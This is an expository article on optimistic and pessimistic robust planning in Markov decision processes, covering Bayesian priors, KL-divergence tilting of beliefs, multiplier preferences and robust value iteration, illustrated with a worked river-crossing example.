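# Optimistic and pessimistic robust planning when the transition model is uncertain

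## Planning with a transition model that may be wrong

Optimistic and pessimistic robust planning are two ways of choosing actions when a planner (a person, a firm or a program) has reason to think its transition model may be wrong. The model describes how the world moves from one situation to the next in response to the planner's actions. The planner can take the model at face value, or it can plan as if the truth were somewhat worse than its best guess (pessimism) or somewhat better (optimism). The subject belongs to decision theory and borrows from statistics, operations research and reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from experience. Much depends on how good the planner's initial beliefs were and whether it can keep learning while it acts.

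### The Markov decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a framework from 1950s operations research. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a numerical reward for each step, and a transition model T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the planner reached that state.

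Suppose a hiker on the near bank of a river wants to reach the far bank, where her trip ends. The two states are near and far, and on the near bank she has two actions. She can take the bridge, which is a long walk away but always gets her across, for a reward of 6. Or she can try the ford, which is close by and gets her across with probability θ, for a reward of 10. Otherwise the current pushes her back to the near bank, she receives a reward of −5, and she has to choose again.

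Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay; let it be 0.9 here. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the value of a policy at a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards. The Bellman equation ties the best achievable value at one state to the best achievable values at the next. In words: take the best action, and average over the next states the immediate reward plus γ times the value of wherever one lands. In symbols:

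$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The far bank has value 0 because nothing more happens there. If the hiker fords every time, her value on the near bank satisfies V = 10θ − 5(1 − θ) + 0.9(1 − θ)V, so V = (15θ − 5)/(0.1 + 0.9θ). At θ = 2/3 this is 7.14, which is better than the bridge's 6. At θ = 1/2 it is 4.55, so she should take the bridge. The two actions have equal value at θ = 7/12, about 0.58.

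All of this assumes that the hiker knows θ. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) point out in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that the Bellman equation likewise takes the transition model as given, whereas in practice the planner does not know the model or has it wrong, especially early in learning.

### Chance and ignorance

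A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias can both have probability one half of landing heads on the next toss. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin's probability of heads is still one half, but someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely should now assign the second coin a probability of 11/12.

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty with a pair of experiments. In the first, an experimenter runs the same policy many times in a single decision process. The total reward varies between runs because the transitions are random, which the survey calls internal uncertainty. In the second, the experimenter draws many decision processes from a distribution, runs the policy repeatedly in each, and records the average for each process. These averages vary because the processes differ, which is called parametric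 uncertainty. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the more common names, aleatoric for internal uncertainty and epistemic for parametric, and adds that more data reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

A hiker who knows that θ is 2/3 still gets wet one time in three, and the ordinary expected value already accounts for that chance. Optimism and pessimism about models concern uncertainty about which model is true. A planner can be pessimistic about that and still average over good and bad luck within each model as usual.

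### Prior, posterior and mean model

A planner that does not know θ can still hold graded opinions about it. It spreads probability over the models it considers possible, and this distribution is the prior, μ(θ). Bayes' rule combines the prior with data D to give a posterior:

$$\mu(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,\mu(\theta)$$

Bayesian updating shifts probability toward the models under which the observed data were more likely. The resulting posterior serves as the prior for the next decision, so in planning "the prior" usually means the distribution the planner holds when it starts to plan, which already reflects any earlier data.

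The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient prior for transition probabilities. It has one positive parameter φ for each possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the parameter of the state that followed. Setting every parameter to 1 at the start gives the uniform prior, under which every set of transition probabilities is equally plausible. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives each state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet prior. This is a common arrangement, and it means that evidence about one pair doesn't change beliefs about another.

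Suppose the hiker starts from the uniform prior and watches four strangers try the ford, and three get across. Her parameters go from (1, 1) to (4, 2), and the mean probability of success is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, which is 4/6. The raw frequency is 3/4, but the prior pulls the estimate towards one half. The posterior is still wide, with about 31 per cent of its weight on values of θ below 7/12, where the bridge is the better choice.

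The prior matters much more when there are many possible next states. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) finds that in a large state space, a Dirichlet prior can need many examples before the estimates reflect that most states almost never follow. With a uniform prior over 100 next states and ten observations that all lead to the same one, the mean probability of that state is only 11/110, or one tenth. The other nine tenths is spread over states that have never been observed to follow.

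The mean model is the average of all the transition models, weighted by the prior. In the river example, it is the river with θ = 4/6. A mean-model planner solves the Bellman equation as if this model were true. For a single crossing, this does not reduce the expected reward, because the expected reward of one attempt depends only on the mean of θ.

The shortcut gives wrong answers over several attempts. In the mean model, the chance of two failures in a row is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. But θ is fixed in the real river, so a first failure is evidence that it is low, and the chance of two failures averaged over the posterior is 1/7. The mean model therefore underestimates the chance of repeated failures. It gives repeated fording a value of 7.14, while the average value over the posterior is only about 6.47. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a general form of this gap that Mannor and others derived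 in 2007. A policy's expected value equals its value in the mean model plus correction terms, and the leading terms depend on how uncertain the transition probabilities are.

A Bayes planner avoids this error. It maximises value averaged over the prior, holds the unknown model fixed for the whole run, and takes into account what it will learn along the way. For the hiker, the best such plan is to ford once and, if the river throws her back, walk to the bridge, because after one more failure her mean for θ would be 4/7, just under the break-even point. This plan is worth (4/6) × 10 + (2/6) × (−5 + 0.9 × 6) = 6.8. But a Bayes planner has to plan over every state of knowledge it might reach as well as every physical state, and the number of knowledge states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The mean model is appealing despite its errors because it avoids this computation.

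### Why estimated models mislead planners

A planner chooses the action that looks best in its model, and an action can look best because the model errs in its favour. The model's errors are therefore less likely to cancel out than if they were unrelated to the planner's choices. Rigter describes how this happens in programs that learn a model from a fixed batch of data. The model inevitably overrates some actions, and a policy that maximises value in the model steers towards those actions. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical curve that follows the noise in its data.

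The effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose the hiker can choose among ten fords, each with a true θ of 1/2 and four recorded attempts. None is worth taking, but there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will show three or more successes. In that case she picks the best-looking ford, estimates its success rate at 4/6 or higher, and expects at least 7.14 from it. She gets 4.55 on average, when she could have had 6.

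Her mistake was to start from a prior that did not fit this river. If the ten success rates had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, as her uniform prior assumes, her estimate of 4/6 for a ford with three successes in four would have been right on average, even for a ford she chose because it looked best. When a planner's prior is correct and it averages over models properly, choosing the option that looks best does not bias its estimates.

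An error in the model does not always lead to a bad decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a small simulation of when to replace an engine, in which the planner estimates the transition probabilities from samples. With 25 samples for each pair of state and action, the estimated optimal value was off by 0.50 on average; with 5,000, it was off by 0.04. The policy was still right in every run. The test is mild because the problem has only one uncertain transition, but it shows that an error does harm only if it changes which action ranks highest. For the hiker, estimates of 0.65 and 0.95 lead to the same first step.

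The danger is greatest when data are scarce. Song and colleagues cite public health programmes and inventory systems, where each trial is expensive and the planner has to act on little evidence for a long time.

### Three responses

A planner can treat its prior as correct and add no optimism or pessimism. It then acts as a Bayes planner if it has enough compute and as a mean-model planner otherwise. This approach is hard to fault if the prior is right. However, Grau-Moya and colleagues object that Bayesian planning does not guarantee performance when its model is wrong, whether the error is in the prior or in the assumed link between models and data.

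A planner can be pessimistic, giving low values of θ more weight than its prior does. One simple way to do this, close to what Song and colleagues do, is to plan with a low quantile of the posterior instead of its mean. There is a 10 per cent chance that θ lies below about 0.42, and at that value repeated fording is worth only 2.6, so the hiker takes the bridge. This protects her from a bad ford, but she learns nothing more about the ford because crossing the bridge gives her no observation of θ.

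A planner can also favour the good models. The 90 per cent quantile of θ is about 0.89, which makes fording worth roughly 9.2. The hiker would already ford at her present mean of 4/6, so here optimism changes only the value she expects. After one more failure, a planner using the mean model would switch to the bridge, while a sufficiently optimistic one would try the ford again. Trying again leaves her worse off if the ford is poor, but lets her find out if it is good.

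The pessimistic response goes back to Abraham Wald, who from 1939 developed the maximin rule, which ranks decisions by their worst-case outcomes. The rule requires an uncertainty set (the models considered possible, without weights) but no prior. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed ranking decisions instead by their largest regret, the shortfall from the best value achievable in whichever model turns out to be true. The reinforcement learning slogan "optimism in the face of uncertainty" has an early source in adaptive control. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) recounts that in 1982 Kumar and Lin took the usual measure of how well a model fits the data and added a bonus for models that predict a larger return.

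## Tilting the prior towards good or bad models in a single decision

A planner with a prior can apply a bonus like Kumar and Lin's to its own beliefs. It takes the logarithm of each model's prior weight, adds the value the action would have under that model multiplied by a deviation parameter β, and turns the results back into probabilities, which form the tilted belief ψ. This moves weight towards good models if β is positive and towards bad models if β is negative.

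The rest of the discussion uses one small example. A safe action pays 0.5. An unknown action pays 1 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, and the planner's prior gives equal weight to θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.9. The mean of θ is 0.55, so a planner that uses this prior unchanged chooses the unknown action. A Bayes planner and a mean-model planner make the same choice when there is only one decision.

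### A second player who pays to move the belief

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the pessimistic tilt as a game. The planner chooses an action. An imagined opponent, Nature, then picks the belief ψ that will determine the action's value, and wants that value to be low. But Nature pays for every departure from the prior μ, at a price proportional to the KL divergence:

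$$\mathrm{KL}(\psi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_\theta \psi(\theta)\,\log\frac{\psi(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}$$

The logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when ψ equals μ and positive otherwise. In the optimistic game, Nature chooses probabilities to raise the decision maker's expected reward rather than lower it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, formulate this game for decisions based on a sample, with the same kind of penalty when Nature's probabilities differ from the observed frequencies.

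Write V(θ) for the expected reward of an action if θ is the true model. For the unknown action this is just θ. A hostile Nature minimises the expected value plus (1/|β|) times the divergence, and a friendly one maximises the expected value minus (1/β) times the divergence. Since −1/β equals 1/|β| when β is negative, one expression covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}_\psi[V] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\psi\,\|\,\mu)$$

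Grau-Moya and colleagues give the solution in closed form, and a little algebra confirms it. Start from the proposed answer,

$$\psi^*(\theta) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,e^{\beta V(\theta)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{\beta V}\big]$$

where Z only makes the weights add up to one. Taking logarithms gives βV(θ) = log(ψ*(θ)/μ(θ)) + log Z. Dividing this by β and substituting it for V in Nature's objective gives

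$$\mathbb{E}_\psi[V] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\psi\,\|\,\mu) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\psi\,\|\,\psi^*)$$

Nature controls only the last term. If β is positive, that term can only lower the total, and a friendly Nature removes it by choosing ψ = ψ*. If β is negative, the term can only raise the total, and a hostile Nature removes it in the same way. What remains is the tilted value:

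$$F(\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{\beta V}\big]$$

The tilt multiplies the odds of one model against another by the exponential of β times the difference in their values. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, note that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. A pessimistic agent therefore ends up with the beliefs it would have if it had seen evidence for the bad models.

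### The example at several values of β

At β = −1, the odds on θ = 0.9 fall from 1 to e^(−0.7), or about 0.50, so that model's weight is 0.33. The expected payoff of the unknown action under the tilted belief is 0.432. Adding Nature's penalty of 0.058 gives a tilted value of 0.490. The safe action is now slightly better.

The penalty raises the value for a pessimist, but the planner never receives the added amount as reward. The penalty reflects how implausible a belief becomes as it moves away from the prior, so a far-fetched belief that predicts a bad outcome counts for less than an equally bad but more likely one.

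| β | Weight on θ = 0.9 | Expected payoff under ψ | Tilted value | Choice if safe pays 0.5 | Choice if safe pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | safe | safe |
| −10 | under 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.27 | safe | safe |
| −3 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.39 | safe | safe |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 | safe | safe |
| → 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | unknown | safe |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | unknown | unknown |
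| 3 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 | unknown | unknown |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.83 | unknown | unknown |
| → +∞ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | unknown | unknown |

With a safe payoff of 0.5, the planner switches from the unknown action to the safe one near β = −0.83, where the tilted value equals 0.5 and the weight on the good model is 0.36. A planner that used the tilted belief but left out the penalty for tilting would switch at a much weaker pessimism, near β = −0.41. If the safe action pays 0.6, a neutral planner already takes it, and only an optimist with β above about +0.83 tries the unknown action. The two thresholds are equal in size because 0.5 and 0.6 are equally far from the mean of 0.55, as are 0.2 and 0.9. Whether either switch is worthwhile depends on average regret.

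The safe action yields 0.5 under both models, so its tilted value is 0.5 at every β. Tilting also doesn't change the value of a gamble with known odds, because there is only one model to consider. For example, a lottery that pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55 is worth 0.55 however pessimistic the planner is. If the planner tilted the payoffs instead of the models, this lottery would be worth only 0.43 at β = −1.

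### From the worst model to the best

For β near zero, the tilted value is approximately

$$F(\beta) \approx \mathbb{E}_\mu[V] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(V)$$

A mildly pessimistic planner approximately subtracts a multiple of the variance of value across models from the prior mean, and a mildly optimistic one adds it. The variance in the example is 0.1225, so the approximation at β = −1 is 0.489, while the exact value is 0.490. At β = 0 the correction is zero and the planner uses the prior mean.

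Ortega and Braun show that the value tends to the lowest V as β → −∞ and to the highest as β → +∞. The tilted belief gets close to its limit well before the value does. At β = −10 the belief puts almost no weight on θ = 0.9, yet the value is still 0.27, above the worst case of 0.20. Putting all the weight on a model with prior weight ½ gives a divergence from the prior of log 2, or 0.69, and this keeps the value almost 0.69/|β| above the worst case. If the worst model had a prior weight of 1 per cent, the divergence would be log 100, about 4.6, so β would have to be far more negative before that model dominated the planner's decision.

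As the tilt grows to infinity, however, prior weights stop mattering as long as they are above zero. The hiker's posterior gives some weight to every stretch of θ between 0 and 1, so if she were infinitely pessimistic, she would plan for a success rate of zero, however many strangers she had watched get across. Only data that ruled a model out altogether could change her plan, whereas a moderate pessimist would also respond to data that made the bad models less likely.

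The tilted value is also a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the planner would value as much as taking the action. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes this reading explicit for multi-stage decisions, where the planner can treat the tilted value of later stages as a guaranteed immediate reward.

The same behaviour could also come from someone who trusts the prior completely but dislikes variation in value between models. By an identity that Strzalecki uses, the pessimist's tilted value equals this person's certainty equivalent under the utility function −exp(−|β|V). Strzalecki points out that we cannot distinguish this person from one who doubts the prior using only their choices among bets on unknown probabilities. We also need bets with known odds, where someone who only distrusts the prior shows no extra caution.

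### A charge or a fixed budget

Nature could instead choose any ψ with KL(ψ‖μ) ≤ η, without a penalty for departing from the prior. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) calls this the constraint problem and the version with a penalty the multiplier problem. The method of Lagrange multipliers connects them. At the β for which the two problems have the same solution, 1/|β| is the rate at which the lowest expected value Nature can achieve falls as η increases.

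At β = −1, Nature uses 0.058 of divergence, so a budget of 0.058 produces the same tilted belief, with a weight of 0.33 on the good model. But with a budget, no divergence penalty is added back to the value, so the planner values the unknown action at 0.432 instead of 0.490. If the safe action were worth 0.45, a planner with β = −1 would take the unknown action, while a planner with a budget of 0.058 would take the safe one. Hansen and colleagues prove that every budget has some β that leads to the same decision. Here that β has to be below about −1.7, so it can't be found by matching beliefs about the rejected unknown action, which gives β = −1.

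Small budgets also have a relatively large effect. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) show in *Worst-Case Sensitivity* that, for KL divergence and other smooth measures in the same family, the shift in value grows with the square root of the budget when the budget is small, roughly as √(2η·Var(V)). In the example, a budget of 0.01 lowers the value of the unknown action by about 0.05, nearly the whole gap between 0.55 and 0.5. With a charge, a small β has an effect proportional to β. A budget of 0.69 is enough to put all the weight on the worst model, while a charge does this only in the limit.

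Both versions describe a planner with limited trust in its prior, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right. According to Strzalecki, applied work mostly uses the penalty version because it is easier to handle. This is in large part because F(β) has a closed formula.

### Multiplier preferences and their axioms

The pessimistic half of the formula comes from macroeconomics. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced it in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), borrowing from engineers who design controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Economists call the resulting ranking of actions multiplier preferences. Their parameter θ is 1/|β| here, so a large θ means high trust in the prior.

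The criterion was convenient, but it was unclear what using it committed a person to. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, partly answered this by describing a wide family of preferences in which Nature incurs a penalty c(p) for choosing the distribution p, with few restrictions on c. If c is zero inside a set of distributions and infinite outside it, the planner maximises its worst expected value over the set, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If c is a multiple of KL divergence, the result is multiplier preferences.

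One of the family's axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, letting a coin choose between them is at least as good as either. Daniel Ellsberg's urns show why someone might accept this. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this. Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences can explain it. If winning is worth 1 and β is −1, then under his formula a bet on either colour is worth 0.5 in the known urn and 0.38 in the unknown one. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour for the unknown urn raises the bet's value to 0.5, because the person then wins with probability one half whatever the urn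 contains.

Under a second axiom, if two options are each mixed with the same known lottery in the same proportion, replacing that lottery with another known one cannot reverse their ranking. In the formula, this means that adding a sure amount to every payoff of an action raises its value by that amount.

Strzalecki's main result adds Savage's sure-thing principle to the family's conditions. Under this principle, if two actions have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome doesn't affect which action is better. If at least three separate events matter to the decision, the only preferences in the family that satisfy the principle are multiplier preferences, with ordinary expected utility as the case of full trust. The proof goes roughly as follows. The sure-thing principle forces the planner to rank actions by the prior average of some transformed value φ(V). Adding a sure amount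 to both actions must not change the ranking, and given uncertainty aversion, the only increasing functions φ that allow this are straight lines and negative exponentials. The exponentials give the KL tilt. Replacing KL with another divergence while staying inside the family therefore means giving up the sure-thing principle.

Strzalecki offers the axioms as testable predictions about people and as a way to measure the parameter from their choices, so these results give limited guidance on how a planner ought to choose. The axioms also exclude optimists. At β = +1 a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.62, so an optimist would rather bet on a colour than let the coin decide, which violates uncertainty aversion.

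The value of randomising depends on whether Nature chooses ψ before or after the random draw. In the worked example at β = −1, suppose a planner takes the unknown action with a probability of about 41 per cent and otherwise plays safe. If Nature must choose ψ before the draw, this plan is worth 0.51, slightly more than the safe action. Grau-Moya and colleagues rule this out by letting ψ depend on the action, which in effect lets Nature choose after seeing the draw. Hansen and colleagues show that when the order of moves does not matter, a robust decision is also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian with a suitable, more pessimistic prior. For the randomised plan, that prior assigns probability 3/7 to θ = 0.9, which makes the two actions equally good.

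### The free-energy account

Ortega and Braun derive the same formula from physics, for both signs of β at once. They require that the cost of changing from one state of information to another depends only on probabilities, that costs add up when a change happens in steps, and that the ranking of costs follows the ranking of probabilities. Only a multiple of −log p meets all three conditions. They then treat a possible gain as a force that moves a system from its initial distribution to a new one. The new distribution is the exponential tilt, and it maximises a difference in free energy, which in physics measures the energy available to do work.

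The paper uses the formula in two ways. When the formula describes how a planner chooses its own actions, μ is a habit, the divergence is the effort of thinking beyond that habit, and a large positive β means the planner has ample resources and finds the best action. When it describes what the world will do, μ is a belief and a large positive β means extreme optimism. Most robust planners combine unlimited resources for choosing with a pessimistic view of the world. The physical argument for penalizing divergence is stronger in the first use, because thinking consumes time and energy, while a pessimist's shift in beliefs uses neither.

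Ortega and Braun also relate the size of β to the number of random draws. A strong optimistic tilt resembles drawing several options and keeping the best, while a strong pessimistic tilt resembles keeping the worst. In the example, a planner that draws two models from its prior and keeps the better one has a 75 per cent chance of planning with θ = 0.9. The tilt gives that model the same weight when β is about 1.57.

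### Models that the prior leaves out

A tilt multiplies prior weights, so a model with zero prior weight keeps zero weight at every β. In the game, Nature would incur an infinite penalty for using it. If the true θ in the example were 0.05, even an infinitely pessimistic planner would plan for 0.2. This is a serious limit, because pessimism can protect the planner from wrong weights on the models it has considered but not from models it has missed.

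Hansen and colleagues deliberately accept a version of this restriction because they want to protect against models that a finite run of data could not reliably distinguish from the planner's own. If a model allows events the planner thinks impossible, a single such event could be enough to distinguish the two. This is a reasonable defence of the restriction when data keep arriving, but not when the planner has to decide once, before any such event can happen.

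In practice, the planner can widen the prior before tilting it, but adding a model with a very small weight has little effect. Suppose the planner gives θ = 0.05 a prior weight of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between 0.2 and 0.9. The weight of the new model rises to only 1.5 per cent at β = −1 and 8 per cent at β = −10. It overtakes θ = 0.2 only when β is below about −26. Dirichlet priors avoid this problem for transition probabilities because they exclude no range of θ, but they still assume that θ stays fixed. If the ford becomes impassable after rain, the hiker's prior doesn't contain the right model, and no value of β can add it.

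### The units of reward

Another complaint is that the effect of β depends on the units of the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs in the example are in euros. If the planner records them in cents and keeps β = −1, the odds on the good model fall to e^(−70) and the unknown action is worth 20.7 cents, close to the worst case. The change of units makes a moderately pessimistic planner extremely pessimistic, even though its beliefs and prospects are the same.

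This is true, and the remedy is to treat β as having units of one over the unit of reward. By Strzalecki's theorem, multiplying utility by a constant multiplies 1/|β| by the same constant. He compares it to the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which economists also have to convert when they change currency. With payoffs in cents and β = −0.01, the planner in the example decides as it did with payoffs in euros and β = −1. A planner can also report the tilt without units, for example as β times the gap between the best and worst values. At β = −1 per euro this is −0.7, which is the change in the log-odds.

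Even after conversion, a fixed β makes a planner more pessimistic as the stakes rise. If every payoff of the unknown action were ten times larger, its tilted value at β = −1 would be 2.69, rather than ten times 0.49. A planner with a fixed KL budget would multiply its old valuation by ten. This difference is a reason to prefer the budget for someone who thinks distrust of a model should depend on the evidence behind it and not on how much money is involved, and a reason to prefer the charge for someone who wants more protection when there is more to lose.

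## Planning many steps ahead with a tilted belief

A failed attempt at the ford puts the hiker back on the near bank, so the value of trying now depends on what the near bank will be worth to her next time, which depends on how pessimistic she will be then. Grau-Moya and colleagues account for this by putting the tilted value inside the Bellman equation. They solve the new equation with a generalised form of value iteration, a standard method that starts from arbitrary state values and recomputes them from one another until they stop changing.

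### One update

The method needs the rewards, the discount factor γ, and a prior μ(θ | s, a) over the next-state probabilities for each state and action. It also needs the deviation parameter β, a default policy ρ(a | s), and a second parameter α that controls how far the planner may depart from the default. For each state, it stores one number, F(s), which can start at zero.

A sweep recomputes F at every state. For each action and each model θ, the planner averages the reward plus γF(s′) over the next states, using that model's probabilities. It then tilts over the models:

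$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu(\theta \mid s,a)}\Big[\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{s'} T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma F(s')]\Big)\Big]$$

Finally it combines the actions into a new value for the state:

$$F(s) \leftarrow \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

When α is very large, the second formula takes the highest Q. Suppose the hiker plans this way with β = −0.2 and the posterior she formed after watching four strangers. In the first sweep, fording is worth 15θ − 5 under model θ. The average is 5, which the tilt lowers to 4.24, so the bridge is better at 6. In the second sweep, a failure leads back to a bank worth 6, so fording is worth 0.4 + 9.6θ under model θ and 6.49 after the tilt, which is more than the bridge. Later sweeps give 6.67 and 6.73, and the value settles at about 6.77. If β is below about −0.5, fording stays worth less than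 the bridge in every sweep, and she takes the bridge.

The method returns the final values F*, a policy and a tilted belief. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to ρ(a | s) exp(αQ(s, a)). The belief is tilted exponentially, as in the single decision, but the tilt now includes the value of the next state. The tilted belief can differ between state-action pairs. At β = −0.2 the hiker plans as if her mean chance of getting across were 0.61 instead of 0.67.

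### Convergence

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded, exactly one set of values F* stays the same under the update, and that the sweeps reach it from any starting point. Suppose two sets of values differ by at most d at every state. After discounting, the averages inside each model differ by at most γd. Neither the tilt nor the combination of actions can widen that gap, because each of them returns a kind of average that rises by at most c if every input rises by at most c. A sweep therefore shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ or better. If η is the largest absolute reward and F starts at zero, the error after i sweeps is at most

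$$\gamma^i\,\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

To bring the error below a tolerance ε, the planner needs at most log(ε(1 − γ)/η)/log γ sweeps, rounded up. With γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 66 sweeps. The hiker's error shrinks faster, by a factor of about 0.35 per sweep, because only failures return her to the near bank.

Neither α nor β appears in the bound, so an extremely pessimistic planner needs no more sweeps than a neutral one. But each sweep takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to integrate over models for every state and action, and the integral has more dimensions when an action has more possible next states. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a version based on random samples as future work.

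The proof for pessimists also relies on rectangularity, which means that Nature picks its belief separately for each state and action. Nature's best reply then doesn't depend on the planner's policy, so the planner can find the worst belief first and then the best action.

### Limits on the policy

The parameter α corresponds to Ortega and Braun's other use of the formula, in which the divergence is a penalty for thinking beyond a habit. Here the habit is ρ, and the penalty is 1/α per unit of divergence. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* gives the same exponential formula as the unique optimum for a single choice. As α approaches zero, the planner follows its habit, and as α grows, it puts more probability on the best action. Because α is positive in the scheme, the planner always favours actions it thinks are better, whatever the sign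 of β.

The size of α matters most where a wrong step does a lot of harm. If the default policy is uniform and one step is worse than another by 1, the planner takes the worse step about a twentieth as often as the better one at α = 3, and about 1/60,000 as often at α = 11. Since F(s′) already includes the planner's future randomness, a planner with a low α accounts for its later mistakes and chooses a route that tolerates them.

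As α → ∞, planners differ only in their beliefs. If β also goes to −∞, the planner prepares for the worst model that the prior allows. If the prior puts all its weight on one model, β has no effect and the method becomes ordinary value iteration. More data can bring the planner close to this last case, but cannot remove the effect of a low α. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, studies a related combination in a single decision, where the decision maker faces an attention cost and also distrusts its prior. One of the extensions allows different measures of divergence for the attention cost and the distrust.

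### Models and outcomes

The order of the steps in the update is important. The planner first averages over next states inside each model and only then tilts. A planner could instead apply the exponential directly to the next states of a single known model:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\beta\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma F(s')]\big)$$

Tilting over outcomes is risk-sensitive control, which responds to chance as well as ignorance. If a bet pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails, and the planner knows the coin is fair, a tilt over models leaves the bet's value at 0.5 because the odds are known, while a tilt over outcomes lowers it to 0.38 at β = −1. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal prior weight on each, the tilt over models also gives 0.38. A tilt over outcomes under the mean model gives 0.38 for both coins.

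Evidence also affects the two planners differently. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees 49 heads and 49 tails. At β = −1, the bet is then worth about 0.499 under a tilt over models. Under a tilt over outcomes it is still worth 0.38, and it would be worth the same after a million evenly split tosses.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the outcome version, applying an exponential utility to the total reward in a single decision process. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers both versions with the same exponential function and argues that risk from not knowing the model is more relevant for a program that learns. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) take the same view in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*. They reason that the randomness inside each model is usually well understood, whereas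 a belief spread over several models must be wrong in one respect, since only one of them is true.

That is a good reason for someone who faces the same kind of gamble many times and can tolerate some bad outcomes, but a weaker one for a hiker who must not fall in even once. If she knows θ exactly, tilting over models does not protect her from an unlucky attempt. She would need either an outcome tilt or rewards that reflect how bad a fall would be.

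Grau-Moya and colleagues use the same distinction to separate their scheme from earlier work that penalised divergence in the state transitions themselves, including Ortega and Braun's. They regard that penalty as essentially a risk-sensitive objective.

### A new model at every step

In the objective that Grau-Moya and colleagues optimise, Nature draws a new θ from the tilted belief at every step, even when the planner returns to the same state and repeats the same action. The hiker's plan therefore treats each attempt at the ford as having a new success rate, so a failed attempt does not change the predicted chance of success on the next one.

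As β approaches zero, the tilted belief approaches the prior, and the chance of each next state approaches the prior average of T_θ(s′ | s, a), which is the mean model. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this limit a Bayesian planner, but when α is large, it plans with the mean model. It would have the hiker keep trying to ford no matter how often she fails, whereas a Bayes planner would switch to the bridge after one more failure. A neutral planner in this scheme can therefore have positive regret relative to the Bayes planner even when its prior is right.

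Redrawing the model also weakens pessimism about anything the planner does repeatedly. Suppose a planner commits to taking the unknown action, with success rate 0.2 or 0.9, ten times without discounting. At β = −1, drawing a new rate for each attempt gives a total value of ten times 0.490, or 4.90. If one rate applies to all ten attempts, they are equivalent to a single attempt with ten times the payoff, and the total value is only 2.69. Ten safe payments of 0.4 add up to 4, so the planner that redraws takes the unknown action, while the one that holds the model fixed takes the safe payments. For β near zero, this happens because the sum of ten independent draws has ten times the variance of one draw, while the sum of ten copies of the same draw has a hundred times the variance.

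In exchange, the planner needs to store only one value for each physical state. It keeps its belief fixed while planning, and updates the prior and plans again if it observes something. Sharma and colleagues give up this saving in storage to let the planner use everything it has seen so far to choose its next action. In their game, an adversary reweights the prior once, and chance draws one model for the whole episode. Their algorithm searches a tree of possible histories while the planner and adversary repeatedly respond to each other's average past play. One version provably converges to an optimal policy, but the method works only with a finite list of models.

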